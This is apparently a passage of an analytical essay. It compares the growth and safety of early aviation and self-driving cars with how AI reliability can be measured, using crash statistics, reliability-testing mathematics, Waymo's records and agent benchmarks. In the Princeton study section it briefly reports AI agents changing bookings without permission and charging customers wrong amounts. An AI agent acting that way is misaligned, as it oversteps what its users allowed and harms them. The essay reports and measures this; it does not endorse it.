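| 1990s to 2020–2024 | World | 1.5 billion (1990) to about 4.5 billion (2024) passengers a year | One death per 1.8 million to one per 27 million passengers |

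Over most of these periods, air travel grew as it became safer. Between 1929 and 1960, risk fell even more than miles flown grew, so we can't conclude that the public ignored safety. But the table gives no sign that flying became safe by modern standards before it attracted large numbers of people.

Air travel sometimes grew without any lasting gain in safety. American airlines carried 1,042,042 passengers in 1936, the first year they carried more than a million. According to Time, they flew far fewer passenger-miles per passenger death in 1936 and 1937 than in 1933, and 1938 was no better than 1933.

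In 1939, only nine passengers died, all before April, and travel rose by an estimated 40 percent, as we would expect if safety attracted customers. But between 1939 and 1946, passenger-miles grew almost tenfold while the death rate barely changed. Time printed a 1946 rate of one death per 60 million passenger-miles, although its own totals give one per 89 million. It called 1946 much better than previous years, but 79 passengers died, more than in any earlier year, while airlines carried a record 14 million.

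That is one death per 177,000 passengers, about 77 times the worldwide risk per boarding in 2018–2022. At that rate, about 25,000 of today's roughly 4.5 billion annual passengers would die each year. Governments would probably not allow airlines to operate with that death rate now.

Single years can mislead here too, since American airlines had one fatal accident in 1980 and seven in 1985. The long decline is too large to be due to the choice of years, but the table can't show whether a safer year led to more travel the next year.

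### Two crashes and a law

Passengers and politicians did react to crashes. On 31 March 1931, a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) Fokker F-10A crashed near Bazaar, Kansas, killing all eight people aboard, including Knute Rockne, Notre Dame's famous football coach. Investigators found defects in the construction of the wing, and the government took the F-10A out of passenger service in May. Most of the aircraft eventually returned, but the public had lost confidence in them and the government required costly inspections. The type soon disappeared from airline service.

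On 6 May 1935, a TWA airliner crashed near Atlanta, Missouri, killing five of the eight people aboard, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce, which regulated flying, blamed the weather forecast and mistakes by the pilot and the airline's ground staff. In June 1936, a Senate committee led by Royal Copeland blamed faulty navigation aids and criticised the bureau itself. The bureau had investigated an accident in which its own work was in question, a conflict of interest much like the one that later led Congress to make the NTSB independent.

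In June 1938, President Roosevelt signed the Civil Aeronautics Act, which created a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents, determine their probable cause and recommend ways to prevent others. A Quartz article on electric air taxis says that the crashes of 1931 and 1935 led Congress to pass the act. The FAA says more cautiously that the controversy over Cutting's death in the 1935 crash gave it impetus. Senator Pat McCarran had introduced his first such bill in March 1934, more than a year before that crash, and members of Congress introduced more than 30 bills before one passed. The act also regulated fares, routes and mail payments, so safety was only one of its purposes.

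Airlines kept growing while politicians argued, and the same thing happened after the Second World War. American air traffic more than doubled, but the government did little to prevent mid-air collisions. The FAA (2022) counts 65 in the United States between 1950 and 1955. Congress acted in response to a later collision over the Grand Canyon.

Flight recorders also arrived late. Regulators first required a simple type on certain airliners in 1941, but withdrew the rule in 1944 because of wartime shortages. They tried again in 1947 and withdrew that rule the following year, one day before it was due to take effect, because no recorder of proven reliability was readily available. In 1957, they gave airlines until July 1958 to fit recorders, at first only on aircraft certified to fly above 25,000 feet. By then, American airlines had been carrying more than a million passengers a year for two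 decades without the device that now gives investigators much of their evidence.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. In January 1954, one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The British airline BOAC suspended its Comet flights while engineers corrected every likely fault they could think of. It resumed the flights in March, although nobody had found the cause of the crash. On 8 April, another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people.

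Investigators then put a Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to imitate flights, until the cabin split. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads make cracks grow even though no single load is enough to break the metal. De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and its test section had survived about 16,000 pressure cycles, whereas the two lost aircraft had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights. But engineers had earlier put that section under much higher pressure, which had strengthened the metal around its weak points. The cabins that carried passengers had not been strengthened this way.

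The Comet supports Downer's argument, and it is a good case to check because anyone could see in 1952 that it was a new kind of airliner. The test of the aircraft differed from ordinary use in a way that the test's designers did not recognise, and the difference became apparent when aircraft failed with passengers aboard. De Havilland learned from the failure and redesigned the aircraft, which is an example of what Downer calls recursive practice. BOAC used the new version to start the first transatlantic passenger jet service in October 1958.

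Three weeks later, Pan American put the Boeing 707 into service, 33 days after American regulators certified it. Boeing went on to build 857. LeCun imagined someone sending the first transatlantic jet across the ocean untested. The actual first transatlantic jet had been tested and redesigned, as he would recommend, but its makers had learned some of what they knew from accidents that killed earlier passengers.

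The Comet disasters did not stop air travel from growing. According to *World Air Travel Demand, 1950-1980*, airlines outside the Soviet Union flew 17.4 billion passenger-miles in 1950 and 237.4 billion in 1970, an average increase of 14 percent a year. Traffic may still have dipped in 1954, which the average would not show, and passengers could switch to propeller aircraft while the Comet was grounded.

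Frightening crashes did little lasting damage to airlines as a whole, perhaps because passengers could switch aircraft. They abandoned the F-10A but kept flying in other types. A disaster can still end one way of flying, even as flying in general becomes more popular. The airship Hindenburg carried 1,021 passengers across the North Atlantic in 1936, but it burned while mooring in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 35 of the 97 people aboard. That ended serious efforts to use rigid airships commercially. For AI, this history suggests that a notorious failure might drive users from one product to another without much reducing their overall use of AI.

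### Boarding an aircraft and replacing its pilot

Airlines have been far slower to give machines the pilot's authority. On 23 August 1937, an Army aircraft in Ohio made the first wholly automatic landing, with no help from the pilot or the ground. Ten weeks later, the Commerce Department extended its requirement for a copilot to multi-engine airliners with retractable landing gear or wing flaps. Airliners still have two pilots almost ninety years after that landing.

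One automatic landing shows that the equipment can work, but not that it would work every night in bad weather. The first paying passengers did not have that assurance about aircraft either, but airlines offered them a much faster journey than trains or ships, and they could judge whether it was worth the danger. By contrast, a machine that replaces a pilot offers passengers little they would notice, and it has to match a two-pilot crew that already works well.

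AI that assists a person is more like early passenger flying. A doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion today before the technology reaches a high standard, just as a traveller could buy an airline ticket in 1936. In a UND article on airlines and AI, the air safety researcher James Higgins likens today's AI industry to the early, less safe years of aviation. If he is right, AI use should grow quickly, as airlines did in those years.

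Assisting AI differs from early airlines in two ways. An early passenger flew with a trained pilot who would probably die in any crash that killed the passengers. A chatbot isn't harmed when its advice is wrong, and a doctor who uses one may pass the risk on to a patient who doesn't know about it. That is a reason to use assisting AI more cautiously than people used early airlines. But the doctor can also discard a bad suggestion, while a passenger can't correct a bad landing, which is a reason to use it sooner.

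Letting AI act alone in place of a competent professional is more like replacing a pilot. An institution has to decide to remove that person, and someone can be blamed if it goes wrong. But where there is no professional to replace, as when a patient cannot see any doctor, AI that acts alone may be more like the first airlines.

Self-driving cars are some evidence that people are stricter about machines that act alone. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, and criticised Uber's safety culture. Quartz reports that Uber suspended its tests in four cities, that Arizona revoked its permit, and that by December 2020 the company had sold its self-driving unit. In a 2023 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, 68 percent of American adults said they were afraid to ride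 in a self-driving vehicle, up 13 percentage points in a year. Uber's withdrawal does not show that the technology stopped, just as the end of the F-10A did not stop flying. Fear reported in a survey is also a poor measure of whether people will ride in a self-driving car when the ride is cheap and readily available.

The Uber case also shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI is assisting or acting alone. The car had a human supervisor, but she wasn't supervising it at the time. If professionals gradually stop checking an AI's work, it could move from assisting to acting alone without the kind of formal decision required to remove an airline pilot.

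### Did early passengers choose the danger?

Defenders of the analogy can reply that early passengers were few and willing. Even if every airline journey in 1936 was made by a different person, less than 1 percent of Americans flew that year, and those who did could have taken a train. A few adventurous or hurried people may accept a risk that most families would refuse, so mass travel may still have had to wait for safety.

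This reply is partly right. Flying was much safer than in the 1930s by the time airlines worldwide were flying 237 billion passenger-miles a year, and some improvement in safety may have been necessary for mass travel. But the standard mass travel required was lower than the reply suggests, and lower than today's. Around 1970, airlines were already flying nearly fourteen times as many passenger-miles as in 1950, even though the worldwide risk per boarding was about 39 times what it was in 2018–2022.

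It is also unclear how far passengers chose the risk. The American government began publishing airline safety statistics in 1927, according to Airlines for America's *Safety Record of U.S. Air Carriers*, and newspapers covered the worst crashes. Passengers could know that flying was dangerous but still be unable to tell whether a particular wing was badly made. People on the ground had even less choice. Quartz describes a European study of 4,000 residents in six cities, in which 83 percent were at first enthusiastic about air taxis, but safety became their main concern once they imagined the aircraft over their own neighbourhoods.

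Early airline passengers chose to fly, but people don't always choose the AI that affects them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has chosen to do so, but a defendant does not choose the software a court uses to assess the risk of reoffending, and a hospital patient may never learn that a program has read their scan. If passengers' willingness explains why early airlines could grow while they were dangerous, we should expect AI to spread faster in uses people choose for themselves and to meet more resistance where institutions impose it.

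The traffic figures don't show how much safety contributed to growth, because air travel also became faster, more comfortable and affordable to more people. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, was the first aircraft that let airlines make their profits from passengers instead of mail, and by 1942 it made up 80 percent of the American airline fleet. More people might have flown in it even if it had been no safer than its predecessors. It is also impossible to know how many people would fly today if flying were still as risky as it was in 1946. Air travel might have stopped growing, perhaps long before it reached billions of passengers a year.

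The history does not support the claim that the public waits for a technology to become very reliable before using it. It is consistent with AI use growing fast while AI reliability improves slowly, in which case total harm can rise even as each use becomes safer. Suppose passenger travel grows by 14 percent a year, as it did worldwide from 1950 to 1970, while the risk of each journey falls by 7 percent a year, the rate Barnett found for later decades. Annual deaths then rise by about 6 percent a year (1.14 × 0.93 ≈ 1.06) and double roughly every twelve years.

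## How much operating experience reliability takes, and how fast AI gathers it

Airlines carried passengers while flying was still dangerous, and engineers learned from what went wrong on those flights. If AI also has to become reliable through ordinary use, how fast it does so depends on how much use it needs and how quickly that use accumulates. Airlines accumulate experience slowly, with 38.7 million flights in 2025. The AI Futures Project estimated that ChatGPT handled a few hundred million conversations a day that year.

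### Why rare failures are slow to rule out

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough cases without a failure that a system failing at rate *p* would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through them all. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the tester needs about 3/*p* cases without a failure.

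Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. Ruling out one failure per billion hours, the target for critical aircraft systems, takes about three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to accumulate them. If a single failure occurs, the requirement rises from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, where *p* is the failure rate to be ruled out.

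Butler and Finelli, at NASA, wrote one of the original statements of this problem for software, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system allowed to fail on one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that failure rate, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the observer should put the chance of a further *t* hours without one at *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. The observer would have to see a billion hours without a failure before putting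 the chance of another billion at even.

Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total running time under test grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

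A single user would almost never encounter such a fault, but a company with a million copies in constant use would encounter it about 200 times a year. Widespread use can therefore help people find faults sooner and prove sooner that few remain, as long as somebody notices the failures.

The other way to shorten the wait is to start with good reasons for confidence. Airliner manufacturers have such reasons because their designs change little from one aircraft to the next, which Downer calls design stability, so the record of an old aircraft is a guide to the next one. Littlewood and Strigini also recommend changing designs in small steps, but they warn that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Engineers can often strengthen a metal part and test that it is stronger, but a small change to software can greatly change its behaviour.

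### Three billion questions in two and a half weeks

We can apply the same rule to a chatbot. If it had 1.2 billion weekly users and each asked one consequential question a week, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together, it would receive three billion questions in two and a half weeks. The table compares that with the time a team would need to check every answer at a rate of 1,000 a day.

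| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed without a failure | Time at 1.2 billion questions a week | Time at 1,000 checked answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 seconds | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 minutes | 10 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 2.5 weeks | 8,200 years |

A given standard of reliability requires the same amount of operating experience in AI as in aviation, but a popular chatbot could accumulate it thousands of times faster than a fleet of aircraft. The decades that aviation took are therefore no guide to how long AI must take. Many uses of AI also need a far lower standard than aviation, as Littlewood and Strigini noted of robotic surgery.

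When an AI system gathers experience quickly, harm accumulates just as quickly. If the chatbot made a serious error in one of every 100,000 consequential answers, it would make 12,000 serious errors a week. The flaw in the Comet killed 56 people in two crashes before investigators found it. A developer that relies on users to reveal its model's faults could injure many more people than the Comet did before anyone understood the problem.

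### Why those conversations are not yet evidence

The rule of three counts only cases in which somebody would have noticed a failure. If people notice a fraction *s* of failures, each case produces a noticed failure with probability *p* × *s*, so the requirement rises to 3/(*p* × *s*). For example, if users notice one in every 100 dangerous answers, ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take 300 billion questions, or almost five years at 1.2 billion a week. No amount of use can rule out a kind of error that nobody would notice.

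AI errors are hard to notice because a wrong answer can look like a right one, whereas an aircraft crash is obvious even without an expert. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a study of several families of language models in which human participants overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. Models trained to follow instructions were more often correct, but they avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers.

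Testers can sometimes avoid waiting for real use by running stored cases at high speed. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that acts only once a month could, in theory, demonstrate extreme reliability in 16 days of accelerated testing. But they pointed out that someone must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. A model can suggest a diagnosis in seconds, but doctors may need months to learn whether it was right. Results from stored cases can also be misleading, as they were for Epic's sepsis alarm.

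The cases are not independent either. Users of a chatbot usually consult copies of the same model, so if it is wrong about a drug, it may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Likewise, a million correct answers to one question are little evidence of how the model will do on others. Suppose questions fall into groups of 1,000, and the model gets every question in a group right or every one wrong. Three billion correct answers would then count as only three million independent cases, enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a million but not one in a billion. Aviation has this problem too, because aircraft of one type can share a flaw, as the 737 MAX did.

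A good record in one use may not hold in another. Zhao cites results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. If nine-tenths of someone's questions came from the easier test and the rest from the harder one, the model would get about 13 percent wrong. With the proportions reversed, the same model would get about 41 percent wrong. If doctors came to trust a chatbot with routine questions and began bringing it harder ones, its past record would make it look safer than it now was.

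Even the wording of a question can affect a model's accuracy. In one experiment that Zhao describes, changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models may be much steadier, but a tester has to try more than one wording to find out.

Benchmarks, the standard problem sets developers use to compare models, do not fill this gap by themselves. Zhao argues that many resemble the tests engineers use to find faults, with unusually difficult cases. Such a test can expose many weaknesses without showing how often an ordinary user would encounter them. It could also make a model look good by omitting the cases that matter to a particular hospital.

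### How much does a new version inherit?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT that October. At 1.2 billion questions a week, it would receive about 31 billion in those six months, which would be more than enough operating experience if anyone could check the answers. But a hospital study that followed patients for a year would finish after the model had left ChatGPT. An airliner design stays in service for decades, so even a slow investigation usually ends while the aircraft are still flying.

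An AI service can also change while its model keeps the same name. Zhao includes the developer's standing instructions, the filters and the documents the model consults among the things that affect reliability. A developer that changes any of them may have to reassess the service, even if the underlying model is the same. The developer could instead keep a hospital's version unchanged for several years, but the hospital would then miss improvements, including corrections to known errors.

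Some evidence of reliability carries over when operating conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) studied a self-driving car that operates in the same city in winter and summer. They assumed 90 percent confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 winter driving situations without a failure supported the claim that the car would fail in no more than one of 1,000 summer situations about as strongly as 120 summer situations without a failure.

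Further winter driving added less and less confidence, and however long the car drove in winter, some doubt remained about whether winter was a good guide to summer. The method deliberately gives the lowest confidence that fits its assumptions, so other assumptions would produce a different exchange rate. The car also stayed the same in this example. The researchers left software updates to future work, and replacing a whole language model is a much larger change than most updates.

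A new model may be better on average and still fail in new ways. Littlewood and Strigini observe that even a small repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. In some large systems with a long history of repairs, another repair was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

Their formula for judging a development method shows roughly how much a good track record should count. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a developer's last ten models had all met some safety standard, the eleventh would have an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. That is useful evidence, but a regulator who wants near certainty would still have to examine the new model.

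The AI Futures Project doubts that AI will always need so much experience. In response to the claim that AI took more than two decades to learn to drive, it points out that teenagers learn in a few months, and that some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. It treats data efficiency (how much a system learns from a given amount of experience) as something that can improve. If so, future systems may need less time than self-driving cars did.

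This is a good objection to the idea that learning must be slow, but it does less to reduce the experience needed to prove reliability. Twenty hours at 25 miles per hour is 500 miles, far too few to measure a teenager's chance of causing a fatal crash. Licensing authorities accept such short tests partly because they know how millions of other human drivers have performed. To accept a similarly short test of a new AI model, they would need reasons to think it resembled earlier models as closely as one teenager resembles another. Where nobody demands proof, however, faster learning could make AI better and more widely used without any such comparison.

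### The proof that self-driving cars needed

Self-driving cars are the closest test, because they use machine learning where mistakes can kill and their companies record how far they drive. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving would prove them safe in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that it matches that rate, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). That distance is 3 divided by the death rate.

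The figure assumes that nobody dies during those miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, instead of only ruling out a higher one, requires about 96 deaths, because the margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 400 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before the cars went on sale.

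In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) asks why anyone would use only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and 275 million miles in just over five months. This is the strongest reason to separate the amount of experience from calendar time, but a company would have to put 100,000 cars on public roads before it had proof of their reliability.

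A developer can reduce the danger by expanding in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for using safe driving so far to make a cautious prediction about the next, limited period. The number of stages needed depends heavily on how much risk the developer accepts. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a developer with no other evidence that wants a 95 percent chance of completing the next stage without a failure can add only about 5 percent to its total miles. Growing from 1 million miles to 275 million would then take about 110 stages. If the developer accepted a 50 percent chance, it could double its miles each time and would need a little over eight stages.

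Other evidence can justify larger steps. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reworks the RAND calculation to include what developers know about a car's safety before it drives on the road. By then, Waymo, the self-driving company that began at Google, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles and simulated more than 10 billion. Simulated miles are cheap and harm nobody, but they help only to the extent that the simulation includes the situations that cause real crashes.

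### Waymo's record

Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and more than eleven years passed before Waymo opened rides without a human driver to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put the whole development of self-driving cars at more than two decades, which presumably includes earlier research and the years of limited service. Early progress was slow by either count, and human safety drivers supervised most of the testing.

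Waymo's service then grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The company had driven 127 million driverless miles through September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By the end of June 2026, the total for the five cities in Waymo's mileage table was 271 million. More than half of the company's driverless miles therefore came in the last nine months of that period.

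The next table compares Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers as Waymo's mileage grew. The first row comes from Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* and the second from a peer-reviewed study that eWeek describes. The remaining rows are Waymo's own results.

| Driverless miles | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer crashes with any injury |
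|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | – | 84% | 73% |
| 56 million | 85% | – | – |
| 170 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 221 million, to March 2026 | 94% | 82% | – |
| 271 million, to June 2026 | 95% | 82% | 82% |

Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo says its method uses human crash rates on surface streets, which leaves out motorways, and follows the schedule of crash reports to federal regulators. Waymo counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault.

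The percentages are based on crash counts of very different sizes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a reduction of 95 percent, which implies that its cars had about three and human drivers would have had about 58. Luck could have affected a count as small as three. But if the cars' true average over that distance were nine, they would have had three or fewer only about 2 percent of the time, and nine would still be 84 percent below the human figure. For crashes with any injury, Waymo's summary of the June figures reports 841 fewer, which implies about 185 instead of more than 1,000.

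This is strong evidence that the cars have fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers on those streets. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have a crash with serious or fatal injuries about once every 4.7 million miles, so 14 million miles without one would have been enough to show an improvement. The evidence on deaths alone is weaker, because deaths are much rarer and Waymo's headline figures combine them with serious injuries. Waymo's total in June 2026 was four million miles short of RAND's 275 million, but RAND's threshold also requires no deaths and a system that does not change.

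Waymo also chose the method and analysed its own results. In its September 2025 notes, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of the comparison because its cars had driven too few miles there. That is statistically reasonable, but it means the results describe established services better than new ones.

The Verge Today reports that critics have also objected that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo replied that this probably could not explain such a large reduction, since even an empty car can injure people outside it. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Waymo had driven only about 0.004 percent of the distance Americans drive in a year. The small share matters if the roads and weather Waymo has not yet covered are very different, but it does not make the existing comparison imprecise, because statistical precision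 depends on how many miles the cars have driven, not on their share of the national total.

An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, supports the main result. The institute examined about 50 million driverless miles. It used a common rule to decide which crashes would probably have been reported to the police, and counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. It could not calculate crash rates for two rival companies, Cruise and Zoox, because their mileage was unavailable, so the best evidence about self-driving cars covers only Waymo's.

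Waymo's software changed during those miles, so its total combines the records of many versions. Even so, the reduction in airbag crashes stayed between 82 and 84 percent as the distance grew twelvefold, which suggests that a careful developer can update a system and enter new cities without losing its safety gains. But a running total could hide a bad recent version, because its results would be averaged with those from older miles, so separate results for each version would be better evidence.

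### Crashes, investigations and rivals

The industry's overall record is less reassuring. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

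Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but it was dangerous with a person under the car. A company could drive for a very long time without encountering that combination. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and General Motors ended funding for its robotaxi business in December 2024.

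In October 2025, federal regulators began investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses. Waymo issued a software recall in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. Before the recall, Austin's school district had reported more violations even after an update meant to fix the problem, which fits Littlewood and Strigini's warning that only further use can show whether a repair has worked.

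New services have appeared despite these failures. Amazon's Zoox has launched in Las Vegas with a vehicle built for driverless rides. Waymo's safety record is only weak evidence about Zoox because the two companies use different vehicles and software. A regulator would need data on Zoox's own miles and crashes to judge its safety.

### Does this look like aviation?

Like aircraft, self-driving cars have needed years of gradual development and have revealed some faults only through accidents. But airlines carried millions of passengers before flying was safe by modern standards, while Waymo spent more than a decade on development before offering driverless rides to the public. By the time its cars had driven 22 million miles, they were already having far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

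Self-driving cars are therefore better evidence than early airlines for the forecast that AI will spread slowly where mistakes are costly. Waymo held back its service while it worked on reliability, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Waymo also shows that a few years of very rapid growth can follow a long wait, so it would be a mistake to assume that the pace of the first decade will continue.

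Waymo's expansion sped up as evidence of safety accumulated, but the evidence may not have caused it. Rides were already growing before Waymo had driven 22 million driverless miles, and growth also depends on money, vehicles and permission to operate. More driving also produces more evidence, so expansion and evidence would rise together even if nobody used the evidence to decide where the cars could go.

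Growth also seems to have slowed in 2026. Waymo added an average of about 47 million miles a quarter between September 2025 and March 2026, then about 51 million in the next quarter. These totals cover only five metropolitan areas, so they may miss growth elsewhere. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo would drive roughly 0.007 percent as many miles in a year as the 3.2 trillion that Americans drove in 2023. Its cars are now common in parts of a few cities, but self-driving cars have barely begun to replace human drivers nationally.

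### What would settle the question

For general AI, the most useful evidence would be a count of consequential uses and a random sample of them that independent experts follow to the outcome. To show that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, hospitals would need about 30,000 cases without such an error. If 100 hospitals each followed ten cases a day, they would collect enough in a month, but they might wait much longer to learn what happened to the patients.

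The hospitals would have to repeat the exercise with the next version and compare its error rate with the rate predicted from the earlier record. If the predictions held through several replacements, much of the evidence from earlier versions could count toward later ones, and AI could be shown to be reliable far faster than aircraft were. If serious new errors kept appearing, hospitals would have to gather evidence almost from scratch for each version, and a developer that replaced its models every six months might never have a proven one in use. Self-driving companies could provide a similar test sooner by publishing the miles driven, injuries and deaths for each version of their software.

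## Is the measured reliability of AI rising slowly or quickly?

Two research groups have measured whether AI agents are becoming more reliable, and their results seem to conflict. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. A group at Princeton found that agents became only slightly more reliable over two years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every few months. The first result suggests that AI could need decades to become reliable, as aviation did, while the second suggests it could need only a few years.

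### Princeton's twelve measures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote the best-known forecast of slow diffusion, both took part. The team chose its measures before running the experiments so that its expectations could not influence the choice.

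The measures cover four properties that engineers look for in aircraft, reactors and cars. A consistent agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. A robust agent keeps working when a tool fails or a user rewords a request. A predictable agent is confident when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. A safe agent does little harm when it fails. The agents attempted two sets of tasks, five times each. One set was 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other came from τ-bench, which simulates airline customers who want refunds or booking changes.

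Outcome consistency is one of the twelve measures. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that handles the same refund request five times scores 1 if it gets all five right, 0.36 if it gets four right and 0.04 if it gets three right. It also scores 1 if it gets all five wrong, because the researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

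The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered 14 models released over 18 months. Accuracy rose steadily in that period, but reliability improved only modestly. The final version covers 24 months and has the same overall result, with moderate reliability gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the newer models were noticeably more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

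The final version also fixed two mistakes. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task where the five results were not all the same, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. In the original tests, agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file they had access to or on websites that host the questions. The main conclusion still held after both corrections.

The size of the improvement depends on the scale used. Overall reliability scores on the tracker range from 0.69 to 0.87 and accuracy from 16.7 to 80 percent, but a score that starts at 0.69 has little room to rise. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a straight line through the results would reach 100 percent reliability in three years. They don't believe this will happen, because they expect going from 90 to 99 percent to be about as hard as going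 from 99 to 99.9. Airline safety has improved in roughly this way, with each tenfold gain taking about 32 years. To judge how fast AI is improving, we need to know how long each tenfold gain takes.

The score can also stay flat while an agent improves. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds three times in five is more useful, but its consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0.04. The least accurate agent on the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent that gets 66.5 percent of tasks right has 0.69. If reliability means how rarely a system fails, the study's accuracy figures measure it more directly than its reliability score does.

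One measure that resembles an accident rate has improved a great deal. The researchers counted how often agents broke rules, for example by charging a customer the wrong amount or changing a booking without permission. The least accurate agent broke a rule in about 33 percent of tasks and the most accurate in about 1 percent. The study reports markedly fewer violations in recent models. A language model judged the violations, so the counts may contain errors. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

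Agents have improved much less at detecting their own errors. The researchers had each agent rate its confidence after every task, then checked how often it rated a success higher than a failure. Random ratings would do this half the time, and the most accurate agent on the tracker did it only 54 percent of the time. A hospital could not rely on such an agent's confidence to decide which cases it should handle and which should go to a doctor.

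### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate at each task length. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

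In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50 percent horizon at 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to a quarter, and put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours.

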